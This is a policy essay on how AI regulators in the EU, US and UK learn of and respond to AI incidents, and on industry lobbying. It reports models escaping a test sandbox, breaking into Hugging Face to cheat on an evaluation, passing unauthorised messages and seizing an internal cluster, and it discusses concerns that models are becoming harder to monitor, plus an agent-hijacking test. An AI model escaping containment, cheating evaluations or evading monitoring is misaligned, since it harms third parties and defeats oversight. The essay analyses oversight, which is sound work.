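*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, raises another objection, that gradual effects do not show that AI belongs in the same class as past technologies. The three chemicals damaged people and the atmosphere, but they could not replace the people who fought them. Patterson had a laboratory that did not need the lead industry's money, environmental groups could go to court, American shoppers could refuse to buy spray cans, and Lenz could find a newspaper willing to print his suspicion. If AI systems weakened that kind of leverage, these histories would be little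 guide to what happened next.

### What would refute the view

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might fail, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that improves them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) likewise defends the framework "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay also names the speed of adoption as a measure to watch, since regulators could act too late if people quickly came to rely on AI for consequential decisions.

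These tests suit a sudden change better than a gradual one. For a slow harm, the clearest refutation would be serious damage that most people recognised and wanted to reverse but no institution could. Even this test is hard to apply, because the view says only that correction comes "eventually". Leaded petrol took 63 years to correct, so a defender of the view could ask for more time on any failure that has lasted less than that. The claim that institutions always correct harm in the end is therefore as hard to test as the claim that they fail, and both need a deadline.

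For a hospital that relies on AI for treatment advice, the deadline for reversing that reliance would be the retirement of the last doctors who could teach others to work without it. Suppose patients, doctors and the health ministry agreed that the reliance had gone too far, and the ministry had the money and legal power to end it. If they tried before the deadline, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect them to succeed, perhaps slowly and at great expense. The view would be wrong about hospitals if they tried in time and still failed, or if they agreed only once nobody was left to teach.

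## How AI regulators learn of problems

AI regulators seldom watch developers at work, so they rely largely on others to tell them about problems. The best-documented test of this arrangement so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the computers of the AI platform Hugging Face. It was a fairly easy test, because the harm was sudden and the victim was a technology company that could investigate it.

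### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The test environment was isolated, but some of the models found a way onto the internet. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) explains that these models inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke in to get it so they could cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the dates and reports that the break-in did not improve the models' scores.

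| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees a model exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage that the models caused |
| 10–12 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to Hugging Face |
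| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the breach of its systems. It contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose AI was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Regulators had no known part in the discovery.

OpenAI had seen early signs about eight weeks before it told the public. But the managers who handled the July outage did not know that the models had been passing messages to each other, and let testing resume. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not, by default, monitor models under evaluation. A legal duty to report would probably not have helped in June, because the people who would have filed the report did not yet understand the evidence they had.

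Outsiders learned of the breach because it reached someone else's computers. Between 13 and 19 July the models also gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI, which no outsider could have noticed.

The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in August that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company's blog post. OpenAI also informed the AI Office, according to Bastians and Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. By early September it had filed a formal incident report, although the title of an article by Hennis (2026), *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests the law may not have required one.

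### Models that are not yet on the market

The AI Act's definitions, set out in a legal commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), suggest that the duties to test a model, secure it and report incidents begin only when a company releases it. The Act defines a "provider" as a company that puts a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage in the breach, so these duties may not have applied to it. The exemption is harder to invoke for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, which played a smaller part.

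Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act clearly does not apply to testing and that its drafters never foresaw models escaping from tests. A European Commission official replied that the Commission would not police testing, but that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which reports both views, adds that the Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

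Even if the Commission is right, the AI Office gains authority only after a model has escaped and affected the EU. OpenAI would still not have had to report the signs its staff saw in late May. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Act required a report of this incident but might not require one for the next.

### What developers have to report

In 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. Under the AI Act, providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to withhold reports.

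The Act defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved. OpenAI disclosed a breach publicly one day after learning of its model's involvement. Because the five days start only when a company learns this, it can take a long time to find out and still meet the deadline.

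In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, also require large developers to report critical safety incidents. Booth puts the threshold at a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. SB 53 also covers some smaller incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, and according to Booth, neither law required OpenAI to disclose it. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure.

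A lower threshold would bring in more reports, many of them trivial, and could overwhelm an agency. But regulators often learn the most from near misses. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers about mistakes that caused no accident, and airlines and regulators use them to find hazards before anyone dies. AI developers seem to have plenty of near misses to report. The OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a model had gained unauthorised access during internal use, which one of its researchers discovered when the model emailed him.

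Little is publicly known about what developers have formally reported. OpenAI filed a report on Hugging Face, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed none on the RubyGems incident, which was discovered later. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported. California does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of reports until 2027, so there is no public count there either.

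### Insiders, customers and outside experts

The AI Office opened three other channels in August 2026, when its enforcement powers took effect. Anyone can use a complaint tool to report a suspected breach of the rules the Office enforces. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report a developer that has not given them the documentation they need. People who work with AI developers can use a confidential whistleblower tool.

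Only the last of these, whistleblowing, could have revealed what OpenAI's staff saw in May. Insiders can report events that never affect customers, without waiting for management to decide that the events are serious. But whistleblowers have to recognise a problem first, and trust the regulator enough to risk their careers. The employee who spoke to Booth did so anonymously, and to a magazine rather than a regulator.

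The AI Office can also learn of problems from its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, if a simple majority of the panel votes to issue an alert about a model, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents and whether people can still monitor advanced models. The experts worried that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

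Regulators can also learn of problems through existing American law. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects US consumers, reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents. A nonprofit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Investigations and lawsuits can bring out documents that no reporting law covers, though usually only after the harm is known.

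### The AI Office starts asking

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Providers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about their stricter duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

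OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their incidents that summer. In Anthropic's case, a model had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. A regulator that relied on voluntary disclosure would have had only these documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and asked for more. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

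In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The question about the number of incidents suggests that incident reports alone had not given the Commission a full count.

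The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which may be the most important question on its list. OpenAI learned much of what it knows about the causes of the July breach by reading its models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In these records, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between models had become more common during training. If future models write out less of their reasoning, or write it in a form that people cannot follow, developers will have much less evidence to find and give to the AI Office.

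### Taking the company's word

A developer's answers may also be incomplete or wrong. In November 2026 The Future Society, Pour Demain and other groups published an open letter to EU leaders. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They call for the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results.

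The EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its strictest category if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer calculates the total and notifies the Commission. If a developer reported 9 × 10^24 because it left out an early round of training, an outsider without access to its data centres would struggle to prove the figure wrong. The Commission can put a model in the strictest category on its own initiative, but it needs some reason to suspect that the model belongs there.

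Regulators have to rely on companies to some extent, because the companies run the tests and hold the records. Tax authorities also start with what people declare and then audit some of them, much as Gujarat's engineers rechecked some of the auditors' readings. The letter contains a similar, modest request. In the United States, by contrast, President Trump asked leading AI companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

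### The American tests go private

Government testers can check a developer's claims by examining a model themselves, ideally before its release, but until recently they have mostly depended on the developer's consent. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes how OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model in the spring of 2026, before the AI Office had its powers, while Anthropic faced pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos. Such tests can show that a model can attack a computer network, but they reveal much less about how it behaved during months of training. OpenAI's models escaped before any government tester would normally have received them.

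In June 2026, CAISI stopped publishing its findings on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

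Critics fear that politics will now influence the findings, or that officials will tone them down to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. There can be good reasons to keep some results private. A detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and companies may give testers fuller access if they know the results will stay confidential. But these reasons only justify withholding details, and testers can still publish their conclusions. American regulators publish car crash test results, so buyers can compare cars without having to trust the manufacturer.

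Officials who see private results can still act on them if they want to. If they choose not to, Congress, state regulators and the press may never learn that there was a reason to act.

### What nobody counts

All these channels are built to find an incident, a broken rule or a dangerous ability in a model. They would probably all miss it if doctors at a hospital gradually stopped checking an AI system's advice.

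A regulator could look for such a change by tracking the share of decisions that people leave to AI systems, or how often people overrule those systems. No AI regulator appears to track either figure. Perhaps the nearest thing is a review of technological developments that the AI Office presented to an advisory forum in November 2026. According to Uuk, it covered the automation of AI research as well as capabilities and incidents. Automating research is a kind of delegation, but it concerns only one industry. Surveys of how many people use AI do not measure how much they delegate, because they count someone who asks a chatbot for a second opinion the same as someone who does whatever it recommends.

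Some records that could help regulators notice a gradual loss of control will soon exist. From December 2027 the AI Act will require certain organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's rights before they use it, and to describe how staff will oversee it. But a benefits office could truthfully write that an official reviews every recommendation, without mentioning that the official has not disagreed with one for a year. Organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to keep the systems' logs, but the six-month minimum is far too short to show a change that takes ten years.

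An overruling rate would also be hard to interpret. Suppose a hospital's AI system makes 1,000 recommendations a month, and doctors overrule 80 of them in the first year but only ten in the fifth. The system may have improved, or the doctors may be checking less carefully. To find out, the hospital could give doctors 50 deliberately wrong recommendations in an exercise each year. If they caught 45 in the first year and 15 in the fifth, they were probably checking less carefully. Airports already run a similar test on screeners, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener spots them.

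Any such figure could become a misleading proxy. If a regulator ranked hospitals by how often doctors overruled the system, doctors could improve their hospital's rank by rejecting trivial advice. Planted errors are harder to game, but they test whether doctors can spot a mistake, not whether they could run a ward without the system.

The lack of an indicator does not show that control is slipping away, and regulators could start collecting data within a year or two if they decided to. But they cannot measure later how carefully doctors checked AI advice in 2026, so they lose part of the baseline with each year of delay. They would also have to question people other than developers, to whom the AI Office sent its questions about the use of models. A developer can see that a hospital asked for advice, but usually not whether the doctor followed it.

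## What AI regulators have the staff and powers to do

An AI regulator that learns of a dangerous model needs legal powers to use against the developer and staff who can judge the evidence. In late 2026, none of the main public bodies for advanced AI had enough of both. The EU's AI Office had strong powers but few staff. The AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023 to test advanced models, had more experts but no power over the companies. CAISI had little money and no power to compel anyone.

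For scale, the table also includes a long-established regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with figures from its fiscal year 2025 budget request.

| | AI Office (EU) | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | NRC (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 71 in two enforcement units | "Tiny", according to the Associated Press | Over 100 technical staff | About 2,900 |
| Budget | €46.5 million in initial funding for the whole office | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year | About $995 million a year |
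| Legal powers | Demand documents, evaluate models, require changes, restrict sales, fine | None over developers | None over developers | License, inspect, fine and shut down reactors |
| Leadership | Part of a Commission department | Acting director only | Two directors | Up to five commissioners |
| Access | Can demand access to models | By agreement | By agreement, sometimes before release | Resident inspectors at nuclear power plants |

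The British figure comes from ABC News, which put CAISSI's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is equal to about two years of its current budget, but may be spread over several years.

The NRC has roughly 30 employees for each of the 94 commercial reactors it oversees. The AI Office's two enforcement units have about two people for each of the more than 30 companies that received its first information requests. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the NRC also regulates radioactive materials in medicine and industry, and an AI regulator may not need inspectors at every data centre. But an AI developer may release several models in a year, while a reactor changes little.

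### Hiring in Brussels

The AI Office's safety unit, which deals with the most advanced models, has about 40 staff, though counts differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 in late July. Commissioner Virkkunen had already told the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, and that the whole office had over 140, as reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the office's other staff do different work, such as promoting the use of AI in health care.

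A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the two units' combined staff at 71 and says the Commission expects about 40 more posts in them during 2027. McNeil's July 2026 Associated Press story, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, had suggested that a similar expansion was already under way.

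Critics have long asked for more staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted only about 30 people working on the AI Act in late 2024 and wanted more than 200. In September 2026 eight think tanks called for 160 by 2030, according to the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). If the Commission fills its new posts, the two units will have about 110 people by the end of 2027.

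Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* explained in 2025 why the office was slow to add staff. It offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. Recruits had to be EU citizens, and the Commission felt pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant in autumn 2025. The Commission had filled it by August 2026.

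The British institute avoided many of these obstacles. It could pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Within two years of its launch it had about 250 staff, including at least two who had left the AI Office. The EU could adopt some of these practices, so its staff shortage is more a choice than a permanent limit on what governments can do.

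For now, AI Founders expects the AI Office to act mainly on complaints instead of checking companies systematically. That may be a sensible use of a small staff, but this kind of fire-alarm oversight can miss problems that nobody reports.

### What the AI Office can order

The AI Office has a graduated set of powers. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). The Commission can also interview a company's staff, and Stan notes that it can fine a company simply for refusing an information request. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are.

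The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer has sales of €20 billion a year and would lose €100 million by delaying a model by a month for more safety tests. The maximum fine is €600 million, so a company that cared only about money would run the tests if it saw more than a one-in-six chance of paying that much. But the Commission might well impose less than the maximum. If the fine were only €60 million, the company would lose less money by skipping the tests, even if it were certain to be fined.

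Removing a company from the market would hurt it more. A developer that made a quarter of those sales in the EU would lose over €400 million for each month it was shut out. But the Commission will find it harder to carry out this threat as customers come to depend on a model, because a ban would also take the model away from hospitals that could no longer work without it.

A ban may not keep a dangerous ability out of reach for long. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download, performed about as well on cyberattack skills as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Regulators cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, but a delay is still useful if software makers use it to fix flaws.

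Another weakness, according to Martino Lena, is that developers still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and the law does not require them to disclose that they made these choices. Two companies could therefore both report that a model had passed, even if one tested for a week and the other for three months. Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without telling companies how to choose. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, much as the NRC keeps inspectors at nuclear power plants.

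By November 2026 the Commission had asked companies for information. In an open letter that month, which Uuk summarises, groups were still urging it to use the rest of its powers, including evaluations, fines and market bans. Voss, an ally of the Commission's president, had also complained that enforcement fell short of what he wanted. The office had held its powers for only about three months, so this is weak evidence about whether it will use them.

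### The authorities closer to the hospital

The AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models and some of the products they build on those models. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, so a hospital that stopped checking an AI system's advice would probably not be the AI Office's responsibility.

EU countries had until August 2025 to name these authorities. A year later, the European Commission was still reminding them, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), that enforcement would depend on authorities being in place with adequate resources. In an open letter about the delays, published by the digital rights group epicenter.works, the signatories warned that authorities without powers or money could not do their job, and that missing national laws left gaps in enforcement.

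The EU has also postponed the rules these authorities are meant to enforce, to December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. National authorities therefore have time to recruit, but hospitals will also have had two more years to reorganise around AI.

Even with enough staff, an authority might lack the power it needs. It could require a developer to fix a faulty system or a hospital to assign someone to oversee it. The authority would find it harder to order a hospital to keep enough doctors who can work without AI, because a health ministry normally makes decisions about staffing and training. The ministry might have the power and money to act, but its staff might not have noticed the problem.

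### Testing by consent

CAISSI and the British institute test models because developers let them. Under President Biden, leading American companies volunteered to share details of their models with the new centre. The Trump administration has kept the voluntary approach and drawn up a framework for testing models before release, in which CAISSI has a role. CBS News reported that the White House finalised this framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has done what it agreed to do.

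Testing by consent has some advantages. Companies may show more to testers who cannot punish them, and testers can start work under an agreement years before a legislature acts. DSIT, the British science ministry, reported that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. But a company can withdraw its consent, and it has the most reason to do so when it expects a damaging result.

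Testers without legal powers also cannot stop a release. In a parliamentary debate recorded by Westminster Brief, the British MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that testing by the UK's AI Security Institute had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Even if the institute had found the flaw, it could not have blocked the product. The government relies on other laws once a product is in use, and has taken powers to bring more chatbots under its rules on illegal content. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

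In the United States, a bill would establish CAISSI in law, so that a future administration could not close it without Congress. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which only sets how much Congress may later provide. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many technical experts it could hire.

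The unanimous vote suggests that neither party opposed the centre itself. Even if doubled, the centre's budget would be only about a quarter of the British institute's current one. A firmer legal basis would not by itself oblige companies to hand over their models.

### When politicians direct the testers

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and gave no public reason (Collins 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). Since then, the head of CAISI's parent institute has also served as its acting director.

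Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

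Critics of the move fear that the centre's findings will be muted, while supporters hope it will get more money. Both could be right, since a centre with more influence may also have less freedom to publish unwelcome results. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy.

Political direction is different from understaffing and capture. Suppose the town's water agency has enough inspectors, knows which factory is leaking and has the power to stop it, but the governor tells it to wait because the factory supplies the army. Hiring more inspectors would not help. This would be capture only if the factory had caused the governor's decision, for example through donations or lobbying. If the governor had decided independently, the remedy would be to persuade or replace him.

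If the White House softened a CAISI finding because a developer asked it to, that would be evidence of capture. Softening it for fear of losing a race with China would be a political judgement, though perhaps a bad one. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened, because companies also use the race with China as an argument against regulation. So far, the reports show a change in who supervises the centre, but not that anyone has altered a finding.

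Political direction can also strengthen a regulator. According to Computer Weekly, a British minister announced that the AI Security Institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The government then promised the institute its extra £120 million. In September, the government had also made Jade Leung, the institute's new vice-chair, a security adviser to its AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This puts technical advice close to people who can act on it, but another prime minister could use the same closeness to keep the institute quiet.

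The EU's AI Office is not independent of politicians, because it belongs to the European Commission, whose leaders must also deal with an American president angered by large EU fines on US tech companies. A more independent structure would give only limited protection. Members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve fixed five-year terms, but President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

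Political direction is less likely than some other failures to block correction year after year, because an election can reverse it. The damage to an agency may last longer. If its experts leave, a new government that wants strict testing will first have to find people who know how to do it.

### What a small team can find

A few skilled people can find flaws that a developer has missed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The centre's testers combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, and their attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business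 day.

The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. A minister quoted in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said the institute also had access to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable before their release and used that access to identify risks in advance. The minister was defending the government's record, so OpenAI's account of specific flaws is better evidence.

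These cases weaken the claim that small bodies can achieve nothing. But in each case the testers had a product they could attack, success was easy to recognise and the company wanted to fix the flaw. Ten excellent testers could spend a year on an AI system for treatment advice without learning whether doctors had stopped checking its advice. Finding this out would take hospital visits and a larger staff, though not necessarily expensive AI researchers.

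Software can help a small team do more. The British institute gives away Inspect, a platform for testing models, so a test that one researcher writes can run on each new model and in other countries. Companies can also send a regulator huge numbers of documents. An AI system could sort 100,000 pages in hours and pass the suspicious ones to a person.

There is less evidence that regulators have gained this much in practice. The US Food and Drug Administration introduced an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025 to summarise reports and help choose which sites to inspect. The next month, CNN reported employees' complaints that it sometimes cited studies that did not exist. Models have improved greatly since, so the technology may no longer be the main obstacle. In October 2026 a group advising the Commission on its civil service concluded that efficiency gains from AI would depend on administrative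 change. According to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026), the group recommended trials in two or three departments by the end of 2027.

AI developers can use the same AI tools as regulators, and often have better models than the ones they have released. A regulator that uses AI to read documents faster may therefore still fall behind, because companies can use it to speed up development. The regulator would probably also have to buy its AI assistant from a company it supervises, unless it ran a downloadable model on its own computers and accepted being some months behind the best models.

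Christiano's scenario adds a difficulty, because people in it hand the job of correcting AI systems to other AI systems. A regulator could guard against this by having its staff check a random sample of the documents its AI assistant had cleared. If the assistant cleared 95,000 of the 100,000 pages, an official could read 500 of the cleared pages in two weeks. But the agency would have to keep enough people who could recognise a problem without the assistant's help, and keep giving them time to look.

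## Whether industry influence explains weak or late AI rules

Politicians set AI regulators' budgets and powers, and AI companies have a large financial stake in those decisions. If the companies have persuaded politicians to keep agencies weak and laws late, extra staff would not solve the problem for long, because the companies could persuade the next legislature to cut them. But a financial motive is weak evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss's standard requires evidence that policy moved away from the public interest, that the industry intended this, and that its efforts caused an appreciable part of the shift. There is plenty of evidence that AI companies have tried to influence policy, but very little that their efforts have changed it.

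### Lobbying and campaign money

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. According to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Older companies still spend more individually. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million, Microsoft about $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures relayed in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

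These totals cover everything the companies lobby about. Nvidia, for example, wants to sell more chips abroad, and all of the companies want data centres. Project On Government Oversight notes that some of them favour more oversight, so some of the money is spent supporting AI rules, and the share spent opposing them is unknown.

Much more money goes into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterms. The money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and to groups that keep their donors secret. The Center campaigns for limits on such spending and describes the donors as one small group buying the policies it prefers. But the donors disagree about AI rules, and in New York they spent millions against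 each other.

### A primary in Manhattan

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on advanced AI models, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Fortune (2026) reported that AI groups spent $27 million on the race. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a large sum also came from outside the industry.

| Spender | Amount | Aim | Result |
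|---|---|---|---|
| Super PACs that favour AI safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic | $19 million | Elect Bores | Failed |
| Leading the Future, tied to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Andreessen Horowitz | $8 million | Defeat Bores | Succeeded |
| A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | $10 million | Elect Micah Lasher | Succeeded |

Lasher won with 39 per cent of the vote and told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

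The race is a poor example of AI money either failing or working. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, and NOTUS counts the race among the group's first victories in a competitive election. But the side that spent more than twice as much lost, and Lasher also had Bloomberg's money and the retiring congressman's support. Nobody can tell from one race whether the $8 million changed the outcome.

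Such spending could still work by frightening other politicians. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the super PACs' aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. A legislator in another state might see the attack advertisements and drop a bill before it became public. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubts that the result will intimidate future candidates, and says the spending has made AI more visible to voters. That visibility matters under Stigler's theory, because industries get their way most easily when the public is not paying attention.

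### What researchers have found

Researchers have looked for industry influence in interviews, news reports, Senate hearings and public comments. They have found a good deal of it, but none of their studies shows that it changed an AI rule.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in January and February 2024, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts identified agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, for example when companies persuade officials that safety rules would help China. Experts identified advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews. Only four interviews included mentions of donations and gifts, though that number might be higher now that super PACs have so much money. Most of the experts worried about industry influence but did not think it had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They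 also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which suggests how hard it would be to agree on what public interest a captured regulator is failing to serve.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 methods of influence, from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology, and counted 249 instances. The choice of articles heavily affected the results. Among 25 articles that researchers had shared in a private forum, 40 per cent described lobbying and 24 per cent the revolving door. Among 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search, 3 per cent described lobbying and 5 per cent the revolving door.

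Two people labelled each article separately. They agreed completely on 21 of the 100 articles and had no label in common on 35, before resolving their differences by discussion. Several of the labels also cover conduct that isn't necessarily capture. A company that ignores copyright law is breaking a rule without changing it, and a minister who repeats that regulation stifles innovation may have reached that view without industry influence. Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they acknowledge that their study does not measure how much capture occurs.

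Influence on what politicians say is easier to observe. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Senators and industry witnesses shared three ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and it should advance American values. At the first hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that caveat.

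In another of Leach's examples, a senator used the image before the industry witness did. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and an Nvidia executive said the same at the third. Using the industry's language also did not commit senators to light regulation. In September 2023, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license companies developing the most advanced models. Congress did not adopt the idea, but the reason cannot be found in the hearings themselves.

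Companies can also try to influence the agencies that write detailed rules. Wagner's theory of information capture suggests that they would overwhelm officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this theory on 2,664 comments sent to US agencies about 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

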